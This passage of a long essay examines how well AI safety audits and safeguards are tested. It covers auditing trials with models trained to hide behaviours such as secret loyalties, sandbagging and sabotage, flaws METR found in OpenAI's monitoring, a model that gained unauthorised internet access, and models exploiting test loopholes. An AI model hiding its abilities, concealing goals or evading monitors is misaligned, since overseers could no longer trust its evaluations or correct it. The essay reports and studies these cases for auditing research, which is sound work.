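Each reviewer also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a wide split. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and the Index counts taking part as an indicator. That is a fair measure of openness, but it is little help in judging whether a company's filter works. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which measures its position on policy rather than its use of evidence.

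Companies can give their own accounts through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary G7 scheme. In a submission published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. It says they had access for some months to versions of the model at several stages of training.

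These figures describe effort, and would be better evidence of how OpenAI makes choices if it also listed the faults the testers found, the safeguards it changed as a result, and whether the same attacks still worked afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues published much of this for a single filter, including results that reflected badly on the earlier design. Other companies could report on their safeguards in the same way without revealing enough detail to help attackers.

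## How auditors choose what to check and how

A reader of a company's own safety report has to take the company's word for most of it. Outside auditors can check some of the claims, but they too have to choose what to examine and which tests to run, and they may choose from habit. An audit can address at least three different questions:

- **What can the model do?** The auditor might measure how far a model gets with a hacking task.
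- **Does a safeguard work?** The auditor attacks a filter or monitor and counts what gets through. In October 2026 METR did this to OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).
- **Does the company follow its policy?** The auditor compares the company's promises with its records and with what staff say in interviews.

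Only an audit of a safeguard directly produces evidence of whether the safeguard works. Measuring a model's abilities shows how badly the company needs a filter, but not whether the filter works, unless the auditor runs the same test with the filter on and off. A company can also comply with its policy while using a useless filter, if the policy only requires it to have one. The bat gantries would have passed a compliance audit, since the builders put them up as planned. So when a company says that outsiders tested its model, it matters whether they examined the model's abilities, the company's compliance with its policy, or the safeguards themselves.

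### Agreeing the scope

The company being audited usually has a lot of influence over the audit's scope because it can refuse the audit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas it wants outside assessors to cover and seven principles for how they should work. A company may know better than anyone which of its safeguards need testing, but it may also prefer that outsiders test something else.

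Custom has also influenced the scope of audits. Until recently, outside testers often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, criticises this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do the earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the model that breached Hugging Face was indeed unreleased.

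METR had already broadened its scope by then. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

Readers can learn something about how an auditor decided the scope if the report identifies who proposed it and lists what the auditor asked to examine but couldn't. If an auditor's reports all cover the same topics, whatever the company or model, the auditor is probably using a template.

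### Levels of access and assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more at the company as a whole.
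- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they would take even less on trust. At the highest level they could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after the model changes.

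The levels mainly reflect how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. They don't measure the quality of the auditor's tests, and an auditor with excellent access can still use a poor method. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose public assessments of audit quality and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

Under the proposal, auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Many company policies are vague and much common practice is untested, so a company could do well on all three without knowing whether its safeguards work. But auditors would verify the company's safety claims too. If the company claims that a filter stops attacks, the auditor would have to test the filter.

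### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of AI models) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
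| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
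| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

Much of this work concerns how models behave. The parts most likely to produce evidence about effectiveness are Apollo's study of whether OpenAI would detect misbehaviour and a second METR test of the monitoring system. OpenAI and METR have so far reached only a preliminary agreement on that test, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce may also find out whether OpenAI's tests miss faults, which would help people decide how far to trust those tests.

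Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

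Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest, including disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment. As a general policy, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. This makes METR less commercially dependent on the companies, but it still needs their cooperation to get access.

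Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team and whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved.

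Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

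The assessors also have reservations about their access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". These limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion.

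Under terms like these, an audit that finds a problem is more informative than one that finds none. If Apollo finds that a model evaded OpenAI's monitors, its narrow access doesn't make the finding less credible. But if it finds nothing, there may still be a problem in a part of the company it never saw.

### Whether audit methods find faults

An auditor may choose a test because it has found faults before, because their access allows no other, because time is short, or because someone has already built it. The most direct evidence for a method comes from trials in which researchers build models with known faults, give them to auditors who don't know what the faults are, and count how many the auditors find. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, notes that auditing quality is "often presumed rather than tested", but several groups have now run such trials.

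In *AuditBench*, the largest study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered 56 models. They trained each of 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, into four versions of a model, and also trained the models not to admit to it. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model, raised this to 58.0%. Another tool, meant to make the model more honest by changing its internal signals, lowered the rate from the chat-only 35.5% to 22.3%.

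The trial also shows that working from a template can change which faults auditors find. One option gave the auditor the results of Petri, an automated testing program, run with its default scenarios. The overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the results for individual behaviours changed more. The auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Many of the default scenarios were about sabotage, so they directed attention to some faults and away from others. The defaults are better used as one test among several.

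These percentages won't carry over directly to real audits. The automated auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better. But it also had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on the easier models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest ones. Since every model had a fault, the trial couldn't measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that had none.

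Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include sound models. They tested whether people could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its real ability. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and a second team had 160 person-hours to work out which. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three sound models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

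Flipping a coin for each of the five models would give two or fewer right answers half the time, so the final result is consistent with guessing. Five models are too few to estimate how often auditors would fail in general. The task was also harder than many real ones, because the first team built its models to fool the auditors. In an easier practice game, the auditors' methods mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagger.

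The trial did suggest a better method, which is to train the model briefly on a single correct answer. This brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was less useful for proving that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is could still use the method.

Anthropic used a similar blind design to test a lighter version of its pre-release audit. According to its Alignment Science Blog, the company trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two benign models. It didn't train those three to hide their sabotage, so catching them would be weaker evidence that the audit could catch a model that does hide it.

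Planted faults can also show when a simple check is enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers altered models that predict how patients will fare. Eight of the planted faults each reversed the effect of one characteristic, such as age. An AI auditor that could only query the models found seven of these in all three attempts, and the eighth in none. An audit script found all eight. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, but an auditor who knows exactly what kind of fault to look for may do better with a fixed check than an open-ended investigation.

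Detection rates matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit would detect it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

(0.3 × 0.42) / (0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

With a detection rate of 35.5%, the same calculation gives about 22%. Either audit is worth doing, but neither would justify telling the public that the model has no hidden faults.

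Auditors also need to repeat these trials as attacks and tools change. Practitioners studied for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether an automated attack generator reflected current techniques and whether it had begun to repeat attacks. The way an auditor sets up a test can also determine the result, as Li, Fan and Zhuang argue in *Auditing the Audit* (2026) about audits of benchmarks.

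Before these trials, auditors had little evidence for choosing one method over another, so relying on professional judgement was reasonable. Using one default set of scenarios for every model is now harder to justify. Readers can check whether an audit report gives a detection rate for its methods, or at least cites a trial that measured one.

### Judging the results

An auditor or company then has to decide what the results mean. If nobody has said in advance which score would be alarming, almost any score can seem acceptable.

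In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman made this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI had concluded that its o3 model couldn't yet give novices enough help with biological weapons to cross the company's "high risk" threshold. But it described one of its four biology tests as nearly too easy to be informative, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results indicated safety. Google DeepMind shared six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

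Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company let the model make several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking these examples, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common.

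Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published a more systematic comparison in October 2025, titled *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently before all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

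At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. In particular, no report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Without that last item, readers can't apply the counterfactual test to the company's decision.

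Two of their examples show how much an omission can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. In the harder format that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. For Gemini, Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

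This supports Stein-Perlman's criticism, though the two reviews aren't independent because they covered many of the same documents. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports were probably worse. A company that didn't explain its judgment of the results may still have had good reasons for it. Both reviews also concern tests of what models can do, so better reporting on those tests wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

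### Publishing the findings

Readers need to know who did an audit and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each report's coverage of nine topics from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86.

On average, reports scored highest on the limitations of the work (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35), and lowest on integrity (0.15), meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access, and only three gave any about integrity. None of those three was among the seven reports by outside assessors. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

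Staufer and colleagues scored reports only on what they disclosed, so a careful audit could get a low score if its report left out details. But when a report leaves out what access the auditors had, readers can't tell whether the auditors found no problems after a thorough search or after only a few days of testing through a chat interface.

Some documents from 2026 cover the lowest-scoring topics better. METR now states its payment policy publicly and marks which evaluations it did in partnership with a developer. Its risk report describes the access that companies provided, though the companies had to approve any non-public details it disclosed. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

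These examples come from outside assessors who care about disclosure, so they are weak evidence of whether companies' own reports have improved. Scoring the 2026 reports on the criteria Staufer and Reed used could show whether they have. The most important item to check would be whether companies now state what result would change their minds.

In one of its seven principles, OpenAI asks assessors to allow time for a problem to be fixed before they publish it. This is sensible when a report could help attackers, as long as the published version includes the original fault and a new test of the fix.

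## Why an organisation may not test whether its measures work

A company that never tests its filter may be acting out of habit, or it may have worked out, perhaps correctly, that it would lose more from a test than it would gain. In the second case, urging the company to take evidence more seriously would achieve little, because it is avoiding the test on purpose.

### When a test pays

Suppose a company has installed a filter and is deciding whether to test it properly. Four quantities matter:

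- p is the chance that the filter doesn't work.
- B is what the company itself gains from finding this out and replacing the filter.
- C is the cost of the test, including any delay to a release.
- L is the penalty for having a bad result on record, such as a larger payout in a lawsuit.

If the test always exposes a bad filter, the company's expected gain from testing is

p × B − C − p × L

and a company that considers only its own interests will test when this is above zero. Take some invented numbers, in millions of dollars: p = 0.3, B = 10, C = 1 and L = 10. The expected gain is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, so the company doesn't test.

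The test might still benefit society. Suppose replacing a bad filter is worth 100 to society as a whole, because it protects people outside the company. If L is only a transfer, such as damages the company pays to somebody else, it cancels out for society, which gains 30 − 1 = 29 from the test. If L were zero, the company would gain 2 and would run the test.

Removing the penalty isn't always enough to get a measure tested. With L at zero, the company would pay up to 3 for a test, while society would benefit from any test costing less than 30. So the company still wouldn't run a trial with human testers that cost 5.

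The formula also implies that when L is larger than B, the more the company doubts its filter, the less it wants to test it. With L at 15, the company expects to lose 2.5 by testing if p is 0.3, and 4 if p is 0.6.

### What happens when firms must disclose

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analysed a fuller version of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become only somewhat warier of firms that publish nothing, because those firms may not have investigated.

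If the law makes firms disclose whatever they learn, a bad result hurts them more, so fewer firms investigate. The public then sees every result, but from fewer investigations. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, even when firms are liable for harm caused by carelessness. If firms must pay for all the harm their products do, however careful they were, the two rules lead to the same outcome, because customers know they will be compensated and no longer care about the test results.

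The earlier *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) was less favourable to voluntary disclosure. It concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information, and that sellers should have to disclose. In both models a duty to disclose makes sellers investigate less, but in the 1994 model society is better off without the extra investigation.

These models describe customers deciding whether to buy. The worst AI harms could fall on people who aren't customers, so customers' reactions would put less pressure on the company. The theory is a reason to expect disclosure duties to discourage some testing, but it can't show how much.

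### Competition and release dates

Competition raises C, because a company that delays a release to run a test loses sales to its rivals. The cost also recurs every time the model changes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that the company has built automated tests to keep up. OpenAI still runs slower tests led by experts. Automation speeds up some tests, but it doesn't shorten a trial in which people spend weeks trying to misuse a model. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in the tests more often.

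Competition can also change what a company does with a bad result. Under the same OpenAI policy, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Those conditions are demanding, and the announcement would give outsiders something to check. But the same test result could still lead to different decisions depending on what a rival had done.

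Promises to pause have weakened for similar reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, and some of them now make a pause depend on competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a wider slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the US and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. They don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

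The institute's reviewers saw this as a retreat, and it probably is. Its effect on testing is less clear. A company that has promised to stop after a bad result has a strong reason not to find one, since it would have to stop while its rivals continued. Without the promise, it has less reason to avoid looking, but what it finds is less likely to change anything. Companies do sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI did for part of September 2026 after its monitors detected a model with unauthorised internet access.

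A warning can also help a competitor. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found a dangerous capability and can warn people who would defend against it. The warning reveals how far the lab's research has got, so a rival may bring forward its next investment. Advanced labs lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Sending some warnings confidentially to a narrower audience can greatly reduce the rival's reaction. Ding also shows that if a lab's only reason for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of accidents even though they speed up the rival.

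The labs in this model already have the evidence, so the model explains why a lab might withhold results better than it explains why a lab might not test. A lab that can keep its results private has no reason to avoid testing, unlike one that expects a leak or has a duty to disclose.

*The Watchtower Imperative*, a position paper from October 2026, argues that developers' incentives to release models make self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. That seems too strong for every internal test, since Anthropic found and published serious faults in its filters through its own programme. The paper makes a better point about who does the testing. Internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine, and a team under pressure to release has little reason to bring in specialists in child development or old age.

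### Test results as evidence in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of AI liability, lists risk logs and safety filters among the records that lawyers could obtain. It compares the risk logs to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted as evidence in cases about dangerous products.

Meta's experience shows how studying its own effects on users can go wrong for a company. Over a decade ago Meta, then called Facebook, hired social scientists to study how its services affected users. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against it in cases about harm to children. One award came to $6 million, half of it punitive, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the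 damning internal findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public, as Vanian (2026) reported in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warned company lawyers that internal debates about product features are now potential evidence, and that makers of AI products face the same exposure.

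If Boland is right, the research was damaging partly because it contradicted what Meta had told the public. L therefore depends on a company's claims as well as its results. A company that has called its filter "extraordinarily strong" stands to lose more from a bad test result than one that has described its filter as a first attempt.

The threat of lawsuits did not stop social media companies from collecting data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from Meta and TikTok with the risk assessments they publish under EU law. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data, including data on how well their safety measures worked. The companies kept this evidence private. The verdicts may make others more reluctant to gather such evidence at all.

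AI companies now face similar demands. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating them in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

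Nobody has shown that these demands reduced testing. It is reasonable to infer that company lawyers will now worry more about what safety staff write down. But the FTC asked for marketing material as well as safety records, so a company could also reduce its legal risk by making more modest claims, which would not harm testing.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR. If regulators can demand an outside evaluator's records, a company may become more cautious about letting evaluators in, though this is also an inference.

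### What lawyers did to cybersecurity reports

Cybersecurity offers better evidence, where companies have dealt with the same problem for longer. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and investigators who work out how break-ins happened. Companies often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation because US law protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. CrowdStrike, a security firm, said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

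In the interviews, lawyers seeking this protection after a break-in often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's own staff, and increasingly asked them not to write a final report. They also often refused to give insurers or regulators anything in writing, which made it harder for insurers to learn which defences work. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers that even before any break-in they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance assessments that marked them in red.

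In most of these cases somebody did investigate, but nobody turned the findings into a record that others could use. The interviews can't show how many later break-ins resulted. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), used 69 expert interviews to examine how insurers and lawyers influence the response to an attack. It isn't an independent check on the first study because the two research teams overlap.

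*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, states that there is no reason why AI would escape the problem. This is only a prediction, but a plausible one. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect someone who disclosed a risk before a fix existed, and some suggested legal safe harbours. The incentive to test is probably weakest in that situation, because without a replacement ready, B is small but a bad result is just as embarrassing. This may be part of why the best published tests concern filters, which a company can retrain within weeks.

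### Auditors and academics

Outside auditors face a similar trade-off. A harsh report may build an auditor's reputation, but it may also lead the developer to withhold access to the next model, even from an auditor that takes no payment, such as METR.

An auditor's contract with a developer can limit what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several possible arrangements for publishing what auditors find. Under one, the public would learn the purpose and dates of an assessment, but the developer could block publication of the findings. Under another, outsiders would not learn that the assessment had happened, so the developer would face no public pressure to fix serious faults. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is less restrictive than either. None of this shows that an auditor has softened a report to please a client.

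An academic who tests a safety measure gains mainly a publication. If journals and hiring committees prefer new methods to checks of old ones, a researcher gains more by inventing a new filter than by testing an existing one. There is little evidence on this for AI safety, beyond cases such as the benchmark developer in Li's study who lost the incentive to keep improving his benchmark.

### Who pays for tests in conservation

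A reserve manager has less reason than an AI company to fear a lawsuit if a fence fails to protect nesting birds, so the cost of checking probably matters more than the legal risk. If a grant pays for the fence but not for counting chicks afterwards, the charity has to find that money elsewhere. A bad result might also worry the next funder. These pressures would help to explain why Pullin and Knight found so little monitoring at the conservation organisations they surveyed, though their finding doesn't show whether the organisations lacked money or interest.

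A road builder had little to gain from testing whether its bat gantries worked. The gantry already satisfied the planners, and a bad result might have meant paying for an underpass. At Norwich, the monitoring took place because the road's consent order required it. The cost of testing is a poor explanation, because several evenings of observers with bat detectors would presumably have cost far less than the gantries did.

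### An experiment on AI models

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested how AI models make a similar choice. It gave four models 900 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. In each scenario, the model could launch a system immediately or inspect the safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored zero. The scenarios varied in how likely and how serious a problem was, the penalty for inspecting, and how the prompt presented the evidence. Each model went through every scenario five times.

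If every problem would make the launch fail, inspecting gains 150p − C points, which is the formula above with B = 150 and no L. If C is 60, inspecting raises the expected score only when a problem is more than 40% likely, so it isn't necessarily careless for a model to skip the inspection.

When the prompt offered a named report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The seriousness of the problem made a large difference, raising o3's rate from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the likelihood from 10% to 70% had a much smaller effect, increasing no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points, although nearly all the models' explanations mentioned weighing expected gains and losses.

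Some scenarios warned that asking for the evidence would trigger a mandatory review, which might cancel the project. This is a kind of L, and it should have discouraged inspection. Instead, three of the models inspected almost every time, and o3 inspected more often too. Tafveez then separated the cost from the threat in 50 selected scenarios:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
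|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free inspection, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inspection costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free inspection, duty to fix problems, possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

Here the threat of cancellation did deter o3, and Sonnet slightly. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the mention of cancellation, their inspection rates recovered to 86% and 96%. The cost of inspecting deterred all four models. Tafveez suggests that mentioning duties and reviews may make an inspection sound like part of the procedure. This could explain the surprising result in the main test, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect.

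The results are weak evidence about people at AI companies. The models had no jobs, shares or legal bills at stake, only points in a single exchange. They also learned from the prompt that evidence existed, what it would cost and how likely a problem was, whereas a safety team may have to come up with the question on its own. A model's cautious answer may also reflect how its developers trained it to behave. Tafveez cites more relevant experiments on people, in which participants dividing money used uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse for selfish choices. But those experiments concern how individuals justify themselves, which may be quite different from how a company weighs a lawsuit.

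### Reasons to test anyway

The formula leaves out the value of a good result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers are warier of a firm that publishes no results, so a firm with good results wants to publish them. Suppose a good result is worth 2 to the company in the first example. The company has a 70% chance of getting one, which adds 1.4 to the expected gain and raises it from −1 to 0.4, so the company tests.

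The incentive to protect a reputation and win customers is strongest for easy tests, because a test that the filter is sure to pass brings good publicity without the risk of a bad record. This incentive can explain why companies publish so many test scores, but not why they would run a test they might fail. Bug bounties are harder to explain this way, since the company pays strangers to find faults.

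Courts can also punish a company for not testing. Let N be the expected penalty for having left a bad filter untested. In the first example, the company will test if N is more than about 3.3, even though L is still 10. Lawsuits that could create such a penalty are becoming more common. Stanford Law School expects the insurer Nippon Life to use the approach from the Meta cases against OpenAI and challenge the product's design rather than its output. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

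These cases could raise both L and N, so their overall effect on testing is uncertain. It probably depends on whether the company expects to act on what it finds. A company can defend itself fairly well before a jury if it fixed the fault it found, but very poorly if it knew of the fault and carried on. The law is therefore likely to discourage testing mainly at companies that doubt they would fix the problem.

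Staff make it harder to keep a problem quiet. An employee who knows that a filter is weak can press for a test, and can later testify, as Boland did, even if no one wrote a report. Employees will do this only if they feel free to speak. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

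Some companies also have a legal duty to test, but such duties may be narrow. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not to test them for a heavier rider or to test how long the cables last. If a law required an AI company to test its filter against a fixed list of attacks, the company would learn how the filter handles those attacks. Whether the company tested anything else would still depend on B, C and L.

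## Evidence synopses for AI safety

Some practitioners would use test results if they could find them. Results on AI safety measures appear in conference papers, company reports and blog posts, and few people have time to read them all before choosing a filter. Conservationists had a similar problem, and some of them wrote synopses like the one the bird managers read in Walsh's experiment.

### How Conservation Evidence makes a synopsis

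Conservation Evidence, the Cambridge project behind these synopses, divides its work into subjects such as bats or peatland. Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, in *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces*, describe the process. For each subject a team recruits an advisory board of about 12 people, split almost evenly between researchers and people in policy or practice. The team publishes its plan in advance and then works through four steps:

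1. The team and the board list every measure that anyone has tried or suggested and that a manager could realistically use. They divide measures finely. Setting fishing lines from the side of a boat and setting them underwater are both ways to avoid catching seabirds, but each gets its own entry.
2. Staff search the literature by reading the title and abstract of every paper in the chosen journals, usually from the first issue onwards. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on guessing the right search terms, and it can turn up measures that nobody on the board had thought of. They also search reports from charities and government bodies, because studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal.
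3. They summarise each test in a plain-English paragraph of about 150 to 200 words. Every paragraph gives the same facts in the same order, including the study's design, dates, location, measure, target species and results.
4. A panel of experts reads the summaries and scores each measure from 0 to 100 for effectiveness, certainty and harm, using the Delphi method as in Walsh's experiment. The median scores determine the measure's overall category.

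The harm score separates useless measures from damaging ones, which might otherwise get identical scores. The certainty score covers both how reliable the studies are and how widely their results apply, so a measure with many good studies from a single region can still score low.

The teams don't formally grade each study's quality. They summarise nearly every study that meets their criteria, and leave readers and the panel to judge each one by its size and design. This may tempt readers to tally favourable and unfavourable studies, giving a small survey the same weight as a large trial, and the website warns them not to.

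Weak studies are common on some subjects. Conservation Evidence's *Are we getting better at knowing what actually works in conservation?* (2026) found that researchers used randomised experiments far more often for soil and habitats than for animals, which are harder to assign to groups and track. AI safety probably has a similar imbalance, since prompts are much easier to randomise than determined attackers.

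### What the synopses cost

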